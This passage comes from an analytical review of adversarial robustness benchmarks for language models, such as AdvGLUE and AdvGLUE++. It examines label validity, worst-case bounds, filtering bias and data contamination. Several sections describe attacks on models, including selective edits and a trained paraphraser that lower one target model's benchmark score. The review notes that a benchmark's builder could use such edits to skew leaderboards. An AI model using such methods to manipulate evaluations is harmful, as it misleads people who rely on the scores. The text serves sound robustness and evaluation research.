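| DeepWordBug on Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 69% → 63% | Qwen2-7B 74% → 75%, Mistral-7B 59% → 59% |
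| BAE on Llama-3.2-11B | Yes | 69% → 59% | Llama-3.2-3B 59% → 60%, Llama-3.2-1B 45% → 45% |
| BAE on Qwen2-7B | Yes | 74% → 58% | Qwen2-1.5B 58% → 62% |

Even the ordinary attacks did more damage to their target than to the other models. Adding the constraint removed most of the damage to the others. In the last row, the constraint also reversed a ranking, with Qwen2-7B starting 16 points ahead of the smaller Qwen2 model and finishing 4 points behind it.

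Some of the most dramatic numbers in the paper are unusable. Several cells in the constrained results come only from college chemistry questions, but Dubrovsky and colleagues subtract them from baselines for the full set. The apparent 37-point fall for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore simply mean that the chemistry questions are harder. The table above omits those runs. The results for the ordinary attack on Qwen2-7B also differ without explanation. Accuracy after BAE is 52 percent in one set of results and 69 percent in another, although that attack does not use the reference models.

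The reference models' scores stay steady because the search keeps an edit only if those models answer correctly. Dubrovsky and colleagues didn't test the finished questions on a model not used in the search, so it is unknown whether an edit aimed at Qwen2-7B would also lower the scores of the dozens of other models on a real leaderboard.

They report no human check either, and BAE had some of the worst ratings for meaning in the human studies described earlier. But the selective attack provides some indirect evidence that the labels are still valid because, unlike AdvGLUE's transfer filter, it keeps questions that the other models still get right. This evidence is imperfect, since a model that saw MMLU in training might recognise a garbled question and recall the answer.

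A further experiment used a language model to write paraphrases. Choosing among its ordinary paraphrases lowered the score of the target, Qwen2.5-7B, by 6 points and the scores of the other two models by 4 and 5, so the effect was barely selective. The team then trained the paraphrasing model to favor paraphrases that lowered only the target's score. After three rounds, the target fell by 10 points, from 81 to 71 percent, while the others changed much less. Raising the target's score was harder. It rose by 5 points only when the training gave almost no weight to keeping the other models' scores steady, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points.

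### What this means for leaderboards

Entrants can't normally rewrite a benchmark's questions, so deliberate manipulation would have to come from someone who controls the wording, such as the benchmark's builder or a company publishing its own comparison. They could choose a wording that looks harmless but lowers a rival's score by several points. Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend independent audits, test items that change regularly, and scores reported over several wordings with margins of error.

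A builder can also produce a selective test unintentionally by attacking only one model, as in the first round of ANLI. Rankings can change even when no particular model is targeted. In *Brittlebench*, a single type of edit changed the order of six open models in 63 percent of cases, counting even swaps between two nearly tied models. Hua and colleagues again attribute part of the instability to scoring. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when a judge model scored the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it reached only 0.50 with the judge, so better scoring doesn't make every leaderboard stable. None of these figures measures how much a deliberate attack could change rankings.

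### Reusing the attacks on new models

| | PromptRobust | PromptAttack | Selective attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack edits | The instruction | The test item | The question and the instruction |
| Who checks the label | Five people, for a sample of 100 prompts | Nobody; a fidelity filter checks similarity | Nobody; automatic constraints and the reference models' answers |
| What a new model needs | The stored prompts, or a costly new search | Nine new rewrites per item | A new search with a new set of reference models |

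PromptRobust's stored prompts are easy to run on a new model, but they transfer poorly. BERT-ATTACK's instructions lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 21 percent when they were made against Flan-T5-large itself, but by only 5 percent when they were made against ChatGPT. Instructions that the same attack made against Flan-UL2 raised Vicuna's score by an average of 70 percent, with enormous variation. A low drop rate on stored prompts is therefore weak evidence that a new model is robust.

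PromptAttack's sentences seem to transfer much better. Those made against GPT-3.5 succeeded against Llama 2 13B 73.8 percent of the time, and those made against Llama 2 7B succeeded against GPT-3.5 38.2 percent of the time. But Xu and colleagues again tried all nine versions on each new model and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. A fixed test set would have to give every model the same versions and score each version separately, after people had checked the labels.

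## What models have scored, from BERT to current systems

AdvGLUE tests every model on the same stored items, so testers can compare models released years apart as long as they use the same part of the set and score it the same way. Wang and colleagues published the first results in 2021. They fine-tuned ten models on GLUE's training data and ran them on AdvGLUE's hidden test set. Four of the models used training methods meant to increase robustness.

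The first two columns of figures below show overall averages, in percent. The other columns show average accuracy for each type of item, calculated from the results for each attack.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Word-level attacks | Rewritten sentences | Distractions | Human-written items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 39.8 | 44.9 | 24.2 | 15.9 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 33.3 | 34.5 |
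| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 41.9 | 29.5 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 40.5 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 67.5 | 63.8 | 49.1 | 39.0 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 67.2 | 57.4 | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 39.0 | 40.7 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 28.7 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 37.7 | 46.1 |
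| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 55.4 | 44.6 | 31.5 | 33.7 |

Apart from BERT, the models without robust training scored within three points of each other on GLUE but up to 19 points apart on AdvGLUE. Of these models, ELECTRA scored highest on GLUE and lowest on AdvGLUE.

BERT scored below chance on all five tasks, in large part because of how the team chose the items. The filtered items had to fool a surrogate BERT that differed from the tested one only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. RoBERTa had the same disadvantage but scored 16.5 points higher.

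ELECTRA's low average is weak evidence that the attacks transfer between different kinds of model. Wang and colleagues cite it because ELECTRA was not a surrogate and still scored below RoBERTa, but ELECTRA did as well as RoBERTa on SST-2 and beat it on QNLI. It fell behind on RTE, with 23.03 percent, and on matched MNLI, with 14.62 percent, both less than half the score expected from guessing. ELECTRA may have consistently treated shared words as a sign of entailment, or the evaluation may have read its outputs in the wrong label order.

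Among the word-level attacks, BERT and DeBERTa differed most on typos. BERT scored 32.0 percent, its lowest result on any word-level attack, while DeBERTa scored 74.9 percent, its highest. The gap was about half as large on TextFooler's synonyms. Wang and colleagues name typos and HowNet substitutions as the most effective word-level attacks, but the ten models' average accuracy was lowest on their own CompAttack, at about 52 percent.

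### Robust training

SMART and FreeLB train a model on slightly altered versions of the numbers that represent its input words. InfoBERT adds terms to the training objective that are meant to make the model ignore noise in the input. Of the four robustly trained models, only RoBERTa with SMART improved clearly on AdvGLUE. Its average rose by 3.50 points (Wang and colleagues write 3.71), but SMART lowered BERT's average by 3.39. InfoBERT lowered RoBERTa's average by more than four points, even with the best of the several settings the team tried. FreeLB's gain was a quarter of a point.

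SMART's gain on RoBERTa comes from one task, RTE, where accuracy rose from 45.39 to 70.39 percent. That adds five points to the five-task average. On the other four tasks, the SMART version averaged almost two points lower than plain RoBERTa. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so a different random seed might also change a model's score considerably.

FreeLB's small average gain combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. It raised accuracy by 17 points on RTE and 10 on QNLI, but lowered it by 19 points on matched MNLI and 15 on QQP. FreeLB is supposed to protect a model against small changes to its input, yet it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on four of the five word-level attacks. It helped most on items that were not edited GLUE sentences, such as CheckList items, where accuracy rose from 37.8 to 66.9 percent.

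Ten of the twelve entries on AdvGLUE's leaderboard are the benchmark team's own, from August 2021. The other two came from outside groups. CreAT, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, scored 62.49 in March 2022. An entry from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with the placeholder title "TBD-name", scored 65.45 in July 2022 and is still at the top, less than five points above DeBERTa.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

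The next large improvement came from models that nobody had fine-tuned for the benchmark. In 2023, *DecodingTrust* measured average accuracies of 78.18 percent for GPT-4 and 67.37 percent for GPT-3.5 on the original test set with the basic prompt. DeBERTa's accuracies, averaged in the same way, come to 60.99 percent, so GPT-4 was 17 points ahead and GPT-3.5 was six. GPT-4 led only on the attacked items. On the unedited sentences it scored 87.61 percent, below DeBERTa's GLUE average of 92.67 percent.

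That advantage varied by task. On QQP, GPT-4 scored 92.18 percent and DeBERTa 60.43. On sentiment, GPT-4 scored 69.92 percent, only three points above ALBERT's 66.83, and GPT-3.5 scored below ALBERT. GPT-4 often answered "neutral" on sentiment, which may have lowered its score.

*DecodingTrust* concludes that sentence-level attacks transfer better than word-level ones to both GPT models. GPT-4's error rate was well above its word-level rate on the distractions. The word-level edits were tuned to BERT-type models, but the 2021 results suggest that this tuning doesn't fully explain the gap. RoBERTa, one of the models used for tuning, also did better on word-level items than on distractions, as did every other model in the table.

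The mix of tasks probably accounts for part of the difference. AdvGLUE adds tautologies only to inference items, while the word-level average also includes QQP, GPT-4's best task.

GPT-4 also beat GPT-3.5 on the human-written items, which may show only that it reasons better.

### Scores of recent models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 121 models on 46 safety, security and privacy tests, including AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and lists scores by task for twenty of the models. Its tables use names such as "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5" for smaller, cheaper versions, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team last ran the commercial models in November and December 2025. Nobody appears to have published AdvGLUE scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

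The table below gives averages over the five tasks for eight of the twenty models, followed by their accuracy on three of the AdvGLUE++ tasks. The last row combines *DecodingTrust*'s results for GPT-4 across the three surrogates.

| Model | AdvGLUE (public part) | AdvGLUE++ | AdvGLUE++: QQP | AdvGLUE++: RTE | AdvGLUE++: MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 68.9% | 60.8% | 52.8% | 69.7% |
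| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 67.1% | 61.2% | 57.7% | 55.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2% | 60.5% | 54.6% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2% | 64.0% | 55.3% | 52.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.9% | 61.7% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8% | 57.6% | 45.5% | 43.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | – | 62.9% | 57.3% | 49.2% | 63.4% |

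The AdvGLUE scores are not comparable with those from 2021 and 2023. Deniz and colleagues used 576 items, exactly the size of AdvGLUE's public development set without its mismatched MNLI part, and the percentages for each task fit those item counts. These items and their labels have been public since 2021. With so few items, a difference of two or three points between averages means little.

GPT-4 scored 78.18 percent on the test set but averaged only 66.9 percent when Zhu and colleagues ran it on the development set for *PromptRobust*, so GPT-4o's 71.1 percent doesn't show that it is less robust than GPT-4. Gemini 3 Flash's 85.4 percent suggests real progress on sentences of this kind, but without its accuracy on the unedited sources, we can't tell how much of its remaining error comes from the attacks.

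AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ both consist of attacked text, and only AdvGLUE is known to have had human label checks. Deniz and colleagues nevertheless call AdvGLUE the "clean" condition and AdvGLUE++ the attacked one, and conclude that larger models lose much of their advantage under attack.

The new scores make the labels in AdvGLUE++ look more doubtful. On its QQP items, all twenty models scored between 45.5 and 61.2 percent, where guessing would give about 50. On RTE they scored between 41.9 and 57.7 percent, and thirteen of them fell below 50. On the same two tasks in AdvGLUE, no model scored below 67 percent. The twenty models come from eight developers and range from 4 billion parameters to the large commercial systems. A large number of wrong labels would explain these results more simply than a weakness that has persisted since 2023 and affects all twenty models.

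AdvGLUE++ scores can be compared directly with those from 2023, because aiXamine's 38,054 items match the original dataset minus mismatched MNLI. GPT-4 averaged 62.9 percent on those items, only six points below Gemini 3 Flash and almost nine points above GPT-4o. The largest discrepancy is on MNLI, where GPT-4 scored 63.4 percent, GPT-4o 35.8 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 27.6 percent, which is below chance. Differences in the prompt or in how the scorer parsed the replies are a likelier cause than such a large decline in ability, since changing the prompt alone moved GPT-3.5's QQP score by 26 points in *DecodingTrust*.

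Researchers also use AdvGLUE++ to study changes to a single model. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines low-rank compression, which shrinks a model by replacing large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. It measures robustness on SST-2, QQP and MNLI as the drop in accuracy from unedited items to their attacked versions. Pairing the items is sound, but wrong labels can still distort the result. If an edit changes what a question means but the label stays the same, a compressed model that misses the change will keep its old answer and look more robust than the uncompressed one.

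### Changes between versions

Companies replace their models often, and users may expect each version to be at least as robust as the last. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested this on ten versions of OpenAI's GPT models, thirteen of Meta's Llama models and ten of Alibaba's Qwen models, in a study since extended to newer releases. Their prompts had three parts: the instruction, a few worked examples and the test question. They tried every combination of attacked and unedited parts. One attack on a test question replaced "happy" with "jovial" in a reviewer's remark about being happy to hear certain actors read the phone book.

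Newer versions were not reliably better. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse on these classification tests than both the June 2023 and January 2024 versions, although it had become harder to manipulate into producing forbidden content. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall. Larger Llama and Qwen models did not consistently beat smaller ones, and the Llama 3 models did much worse than their predecessors. The Llama results call for some caution because the list mixes instruction-tuned models with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may fail only because they don't give a label.

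Weekly tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, starting in late January 2024, showed that results could change while a model's name stayed the same. A robustness score for a commercial model therefore needs to be reported with a date and an exact version.

aiXamine's results on AdvGLUE's public items are similarly uneven. GPT-5 mini scored eight points higher than GPT-4o, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored two points lower than Grok 4 Fast. Size helps up to a point. On the average of AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rise from 52.2 percent at 0.8 billion parameters to 65.1 at 4 billion, but only to 69.8 at 27 billion, and the 122-billion-parameter version scores 69.2.

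### Surface edits on other data

Small fine-tuned classifiers remain easy to fool. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five BERT-type models that classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Adding diacritics, the optional marks for short vowels, lowered AraBERT's accuracy from 94 to 2 percent, but MARBERT's only from 99 to 94 percent. MARBERT also did best when the attack swapped letters for look-alikes, which the researchers link to its training on varied and messy tweets.

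AraBERT's accuracy fell sharply because the tweets used for fine-tuning contained no diacritics, so the attack turned familiar words into unfamiliar strings by adding them. Deleting all diacritics before classification would probably restore most of the lost accuracy. Training on attacked examples raised AraBERT's accuracy against this attack to only 22.6 percent.

The paraphrase attack gives a less reliable result. A summarising model wrote one set of sentences for all five classifiers, which then scored between 11 and 28 percent on a two-label task. As with the QQP items in AdvGLUE++, scores so far below chance may mean that many edits changed the correct label. Alajmi and colleagues judged the paraphrases by automatic similarity scores, and the paraphrases changed 83 percent of the text on average. In one of their examples, the original sentence said that a friend is someone who comforts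 you in hard times, and the paraphrase left out the part about comforting.

Jev, a much newer kind of classifier, holds up better. It is a commercial model that returns a probability, an option or a level instead of text. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks it on 862 questions from uses such as customer support and content moderation, not from GLUE. The attacks are adaptive, since the team searched for new edits against Jev itself, and the team counted only questions that Jev had answered correctly before the edit.

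| Edit | Correct decisions turned into errors |
|---|---|
| None (same request sent again) | 0.17% |
| New order of answer options | 2.4% |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| Changed characters | 24.1% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that small edits barely affect Jev. This is fair for synonyms and paraphrases but not for character edits, which caused errors in nearly a quarter of its decisions, though successful attacks needed a median of 578 queries. The same character edits, reused on eight open models without a new search, caused errors in 7 to 13 percent of cases. Jev was more vulnerable to persuasion than to changes in wording. Adding an argument for a wrong answer turned 77.2 percent of its correct decisions into errors, though this attack does not edit the original text.

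Two features of the test may make Jev look more robust to wording than it is. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is the one Jev gave consistently in ten runs, so the set favours questions on which Jev was already stable. Language models also checked whether each edit preserved the correct answer, and they applied stricter criteria to edits that had fooled a model. This stricter check, the reverse of AdvGLUE's transfer filter, removes more invalid attacks but may also discard some valid ones.

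### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Rereading a sentence during those steps might help them recognize "bybble" as "bubble", but hardly anyone has tested this on attacked classification items.

Most of the recent evidence concerns other kinds of pressure. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally stick to correct answers better than GPT-4o when a user keeps challenging them. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from and found that the reasoning models did worse in areas such as privacy and toxicity. They used several tests from *DecodingTrust*, but not AdvGLUE or AdvGLUE++. They tested robustness with questions about recent news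 and did not edit the wording.

Hu and colleagues directly compared two versions of an open decision model on edited text. One version had additional training and could reason before answering. Character edits, synonyms and paraphrases together caused errors in 6.2 percent of cases without reasoning and 6.1 percent with it. The edits came from a search against Jev, so a new search against each version might have given a different result.

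DeepSeek made small reasoning models by distillation, in this case by training existing models to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1. Deniz and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.9 percent across AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ before this training and 2.6 percent after it. They call this a collapse of robustness and argue that imitation made the model overconfident, so that small changes in the input cause large changes in the output.

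A score of 2.6 percent is so far below guessing that the model must usually have failed to give a usable label, possibly because aiXamine stops every reply after 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may be too few for a model that reasons at length. Another of DeepSeek's distilled models, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 percent under the same conditions, so distillation does not always lead to such a low score.

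To support their explanation, Deniz and colleagues compared the internal representations of the original and distilled Llama models on 50 attacked SST-2 sentences and found almost no similarity. This shows that the training changed the model substantially, but not that it made the model sensitive to attacks. Running both models on the unedited sentences, with a higher limit on reply length, would show whether the attacks contributed to the low score.

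## What a score can and cannot establish

Robust accuracy covers only the edits in the test set, but someone worried about attackers usually wants to know the model's worst-case accuracy. This is the share of sentences the model would still get right whatever permitted edit an attacker chose, and no fixed test set measures it.

### The worst-case bound

Let *V*(*x*) be the set of all edits of a source example *x* that the rules of the attack permit and that keep its correct label *y*. The set includes *x* itself, unedited. With *N* source examples, the worst-case accuracy of a model *f* is

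*W* = (1/*N*) Σ min **1**[*f*(*x*′) = *y*] over all *x*′ in *V*(*x*)

The minimum is 1 if the model is right on every permitted version of the sentence and 0 if it is wrong on even one. A fixed test set with one valid edit *A*(*x*) for each source example measures

*R* = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*f*(*A*(*x*)) = *y*]

The minimum over a set is never larger than the value for any one member, so *W* ≤ *R*. If a model gets 30 of 100 valid edits wrong, its worst-case accuracy is at most 70 percent, and each of the 30 errors demonstrates a weakness. The 70 correct answers establish much less, because the test tries only one version of each sentence. Under Zang and colleagues' substitution method, a sentence with eight replaceable words has about 430 million versions, so the model's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent.

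Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, points out that an attack gives only a lower bound on the true error rate, because a model that survives one attack may still fail under another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, treats even adaptive attacks as giving only an upper bound on robustness. The bound can be very loose. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that some classifiers looked robust under established attacks, but a stronger attack showed that they were not.

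The bound also depends on valid labels. If an edit reverses the meaning of a sentence but the label stays the same, a model that classifies the new sentence correctly is marked wrong, and *R* can fall below *W*. Low scores on the parts of AdvGLUE++ with doubtful labels therefore don't establish an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Several attacks on the same sentence

Running more attacks tightens the bound only if the tester combines the results item by item. Goodfellow gives an example with two test items and two attacks. The first attack causes an error only on the first item, and the second only on the second. Each attack has an error rate of 50 percent, so the model appears to be right half the time in a table of results by attack. But an attacker who can choose the better attack for each item succeeds every time. With *n* items and *n* attacks that each break a different item,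 every attack has an error rate of 1/*n*, while the combined rate is 100 percent.

Research on images shows how large the difference can be. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested five defences on 660 attacked versions of each image. The defence that did best against its most damaging single attack had 30.7 percent accuracy under that attack. Its accuracy was only 0.3 percent when an image counted as correct only if the model got all 660 versions right.

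Wang and colleagues write that AdvGLUE lets developers compare ordinary conditions with "approximately worst-case adversarial scenarios". This overstates what the benchmark can do, because the attack programs searched for edits that caused errors in BERT and RoBERTa, not in the model under test. The AdvGLUE averages also count each attacked version of a sentence separately. Many source sentences have several versions, so without new attacks or annotation, a tester could get a tighter bound on worst-case accuracy by counting a sentence as correct only if the model gets every version right.

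### What filtering does to the bound

In the cases discussed so far, every source example had an attacked version. AdvGLUE keeps an automatically edited sentence only if it fooled all three surrogate models and passed the later filters, so it omits the sentences that the attacks failed to break.

Suppose the attacks start from 1,000 sentences, and 100 valid attacked examples survive, each from a different sentence. A new model gets 40 of the 100 right. Its worst-case accuracy on those 100 sentences is at most 40 percent. The test contains no attacks on the other 900, and the model might resist every permitted edit of all of them. Its worst-case accuracy on the original task could therefore be as high as

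(40 + 900) / 1,000 = 94 percent

The reported score of 40 percent is no longer an upper bound for that task. It could be far too low for the 1,000 sentences, or too high if the model fails under edits that nobody tried.

The test portion of AdvGLUE's QQP data has about 900 source question pairs, but the test set includes only 357 attacked versions of them, so at least 60 percent of the pairs have none. Even if a model failed all 357, the test would have exposed a weakness on at most 40 percent of the pairs.

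Xu and colleagues' filter for PromptAttack avoids this problem by restoring the unedited source example whenever it rejects an attack. Every source example then stays in the calculation, and the bound holds for the original task as long as the remaining edits are valid, although the score is less dramatic.

### Rankings depend on whose failures the builders keep

Filtering can also change which model looks best. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 of 100 attacked items, so both score 80 percent, and five of those failures are the same. If the builders keep only the 20 items A failed, A scores zero and B scores 75 percent, because B failed five of them. Keeping only B's failures reverses the result.

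Requiring an item to fool both models treats A and B alike, but it doesn't help with a third model. Suppose model C fails 30 of the 100 items, including four of A's failures, four of B's and one of the five failures that A and B share.

| Model | All 100 items | A's 20 failures | B's 20 failures | The 5 shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
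| C | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

C is the weakest model on the full set but has the highest score on all three selections. Most of its errors are on items that A and B got right, and the builders removed those items.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to tests built from a model's failures mainly because a new model can top the leaderboard either by making fewer errors than the model used for selection or just by making different ones. Developers could even aim for different errors by avoiding the earlier model's training data. Bowman and Dahl add that selection removes skills the earlier model had mastered, which a good test of the task should still cover. They also note that one could build a benchmark for any imperfect model entirely from its own errors.

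The loss of coverage matters less for AdvGLUE than for a general language test, because Wang and colleagues offer it as a supplement and ask developers to report GLUE scores too. The objection about different errors still applies in full.

Phang and colleagues provide the best measurements of the bias. On the full MNLI set, most of their 18 models scored between 80 and 90 percent. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, and the scores were so close that a few items could change the ranking. When they filtered with the same pretrained model they were testing, that model never rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest fell several places. This happened even though they had fine-tuned separate copies for filtering and testing. BERT and RoBERTa have the same disadvantage on AdvGLUE.

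The bias was milder on two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where the stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering, though their exact order changed. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but they expect such a group to keep selecting items that annotators dispute. AdvGLUE's group was not very varied, since two of its three surrogates were built from RoBERTa.

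An attack can favour one model even without any filtering afterwards. In Dubrovsky and colleagues' tests of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the model that BAE attacked scored lower than the other. Llama-3.1-8B led by 60 to 52 percent after BAE attacked Qwen2-7B, and Qwen2-7B led by 69 to 53 percent after BAE attacked Llama-3.1-8B. The first result is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports a much smaller drop in Qwen2-7B's score.

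### Does transfer answer the objection?

Wang and colleagues respond to Bowman and Dahl's criticism by arguing that careful filtering solves the problem. Their items had to fool several surrogates, and they argue that such items expose weaknesses shared by models of different architectures. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, which scored lower on average than RoBERTa even though it was not a surrogate and was pretrained differently.

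ELECTRA's average is low because it scored far below chance on RTE and MNLI. On RTE, it got only 70 of 304 items right, or 23 percent. Of those items, 123 are labeled "entailment" and 181 "not entailment", so a program that always answered "entailment" would score 40.46 percent, exactly what BERT scored, and one that always answered "not entailment" would score higher. ELECTRA's answers must therefore have gone against the labels systematically.

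Very strong transfer could in principle have this effect, but it seems unlikely here. The surrogates got every filtered item wrong, so a model that shared all their errors would score close to zero on those items. A second RoBERTa should share more of those errors than ELECTRA does, yet it scored 45.39 percent. DeBERTa, which had the same accuracy as ELECTRA on unedited RTE items (90.25 percent), scored 78.95 percent.

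Swapped labels would explain ELECTRA's RTE score more simply. If the evaluation had reversed the two labels, ELECTRA's real accuracy would be 77 percent, close to DeBERTa's, and its AdvGLUE average would rise from 41.7 to about 52.5, above RoBERTa's 50.2. Nothing in the paper confirms such a mistake, and ELECTRA may have relied on some misleading cue instead. But on the three tasks where it did not score far below chance, ELECTRA averaged 56.0 and RoBERTa 53.5. The claim that ELECTRA is less robust than a surrogate rests entirely on RTE and MNLI, and its score on the matched part of MNLI is just as odd.

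Other results better show how far the attacks transfer. All three surrogates would score zero on the filtered word-level items, but the RoBERTa model with a new random seed averaged 56 percent. More than half of the errors therefore seem to come from particular training runs, not from the architecture, let alone from language models in general. DeBERTa averaged 67 percent, so it got 33 percent wrong, compared with 4 to 10 percent on unedited GLUE items. Some weaknesses are shared, as Wang and colleagues say, or at least the selected sentences are hard for many models.

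Transfer of this kind shows that other models make some of the surrogates' errors, but it doesn't remove the bias that Bowman and Dahl describe. The test set couldn't include errors that only ELECTRA or GPT-4 would make, so a model still gets a higher score by differing from BERT and RoBERTa.

### Ability and robustness

A model may also score well on an attacked test set because it is better at the task, not because small edits affect it less. This problem is clearest for the human-written items, such as the puzzle about cleaning a house, because they have no unedited version to compare against.

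*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. For each model's ability score, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that differed most between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the ability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, where 100 percent means that both put the models in the same order. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, and the paper calls anything under 40 percent low.

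ANLI, from which AdvGLUE takes 193 items, correlated 81.5 percent with ability. By this measure, it tests general ability as much as the ability tests do. The correlations for the GLUE tasks were lower and more mixed.

| Task | GLUE | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 40% | 55% | 36% |
| QQP | 47% | 39% | 74% |
| MNLI, matched | 51% | 55% | 39% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 44% | 54% | 28% |
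| QNLI | 25% | 43% | 13% |
| RTE | 39% | 60% | 29% |
| Average | 41% | 51% | 37% |

If the attacks isolated a property separate from ability, AdvGLUE scores should correlate with ability less strongly than GLUE scores do. On five of the six parts, they correlate more strongly. But with only 26 models, a difference of ten points between two correlations could easily be chance, so it is safest to conclude, as Ren and colleagues do, that AdvGLUE does not clearly separate robustness from performance on GLUE.

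AdvGLUE++ has a lower average score, but wrong labels would also lower the average by adding noise to the scores. On QQP, however, if most of the labels were wrong, more capable models should score lower and the correlation would be negative. The correlation is 74 percent, which is evidence against changed labels being the cause of the low QQP scores, at least for these models. The correlation measures only how the models rank, and the ranking could be consistent even if every model scored close to 50 percent.

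A test whose scores correlate with ability can still be useful, since more capable models may really be harder to fool. But a higher score is poor evidence that a new defence works unless the tester also reports benign accuracy. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI safety and governance, still recommends using ANLI and AdvGLUE together and always reporting clean and attacked results side by side. Testers can do this for AdvGLUE's edited sentences but not for ANLI's items.

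### Test items in the training data

A model's web training data may include AdvGLUE's sentences and their labels, so a high score may reflect memorized answers rather than robustness.

*AdEval* (2025) reports that fine-tuning small language models on existing test data raised their accuracy on that data by more than 20 percent but had little effect on their accuracy on newly generated questions. The increase would probably be smaller for an ordinary model, because deliberate fine-tuning is a far stronger exposure than a few copies of the test data in a huge collection of web pages.

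Nobody appears to have measured leakage for AdvGLUE, but its two release dates allow a rough check. The development items came out in 2021 and the test items in January 2024, so a model whose training data ends between those dates could have seen only the development items. If it does clearly better on those than on the test items, leakage is a likely cause. The tester would need to use the same prompt for both sets and compare results for each type of attack, because the sets are small and contain different mixes of attacks.

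Writing new edits of the old sentences would not fully solve the problem, because GLUE's development labels have been public for even longer. A model might have memorized the original's label and repeat it for the edited version, which would help it on valid attacks and hurt it on edits that change the meaning. A clean test needs new source sentences as well as new edits. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider move from fixed tests to ones that generate new items, but notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging the quality of those items. For attacked text, this again leaves open who checks the labels.

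### Old attacks on new models

The worst-case bound from a fixed set also becomes less informative over time, though it remains true. The set's edits exploit how particular models split words and which cues they learned, so later models may get those sentences right while remaining vulnerable to other edits. The score then rises even though a determined attacker would find the new model no harder to fool.

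There is little direct evidence on ageing. Dubrovsky and colleagues found that DeepWordBug did less damage than BAE, and conclude that modern models are considerably more resistant to character edits. But they compared two attacks on the same models, not one attack on old and new models. It is also unclear how much damage DeepWordBug does. In their comparison of three models of similar size, DeepWordBug without the added constraint lowered the target's accuracy by 8 to 15 points, but in a separate run it had no effect on Qwen2-7B. Hu and colleagues' character edits did much more damage to Jev, the model they were made for, than to eight other models. The models differed, so this only hints at what a reused set can miss.

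Ageing also makes it harder to tell good models apart. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81 percent. An improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent removes the same share of errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. AdvGLUE has not reached scores that high, since the best recent score on its public items is about 85 percent.

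### Fixed test sets beside adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack avoids several of these problems. It searches for weaknesses in the model under test, can start from new sentences, and gives a tighter bound when its edits are valid. However, it requires more access to the model, more queries and more labour.

| | Fixed test set | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Answers only | Usually probabilities, sometimes gradients |
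| Label checks | Once, for every model | Again for every model |
| Comparing two models | Both answer the same items | Each faces different items, so luck and search effort affect the result |
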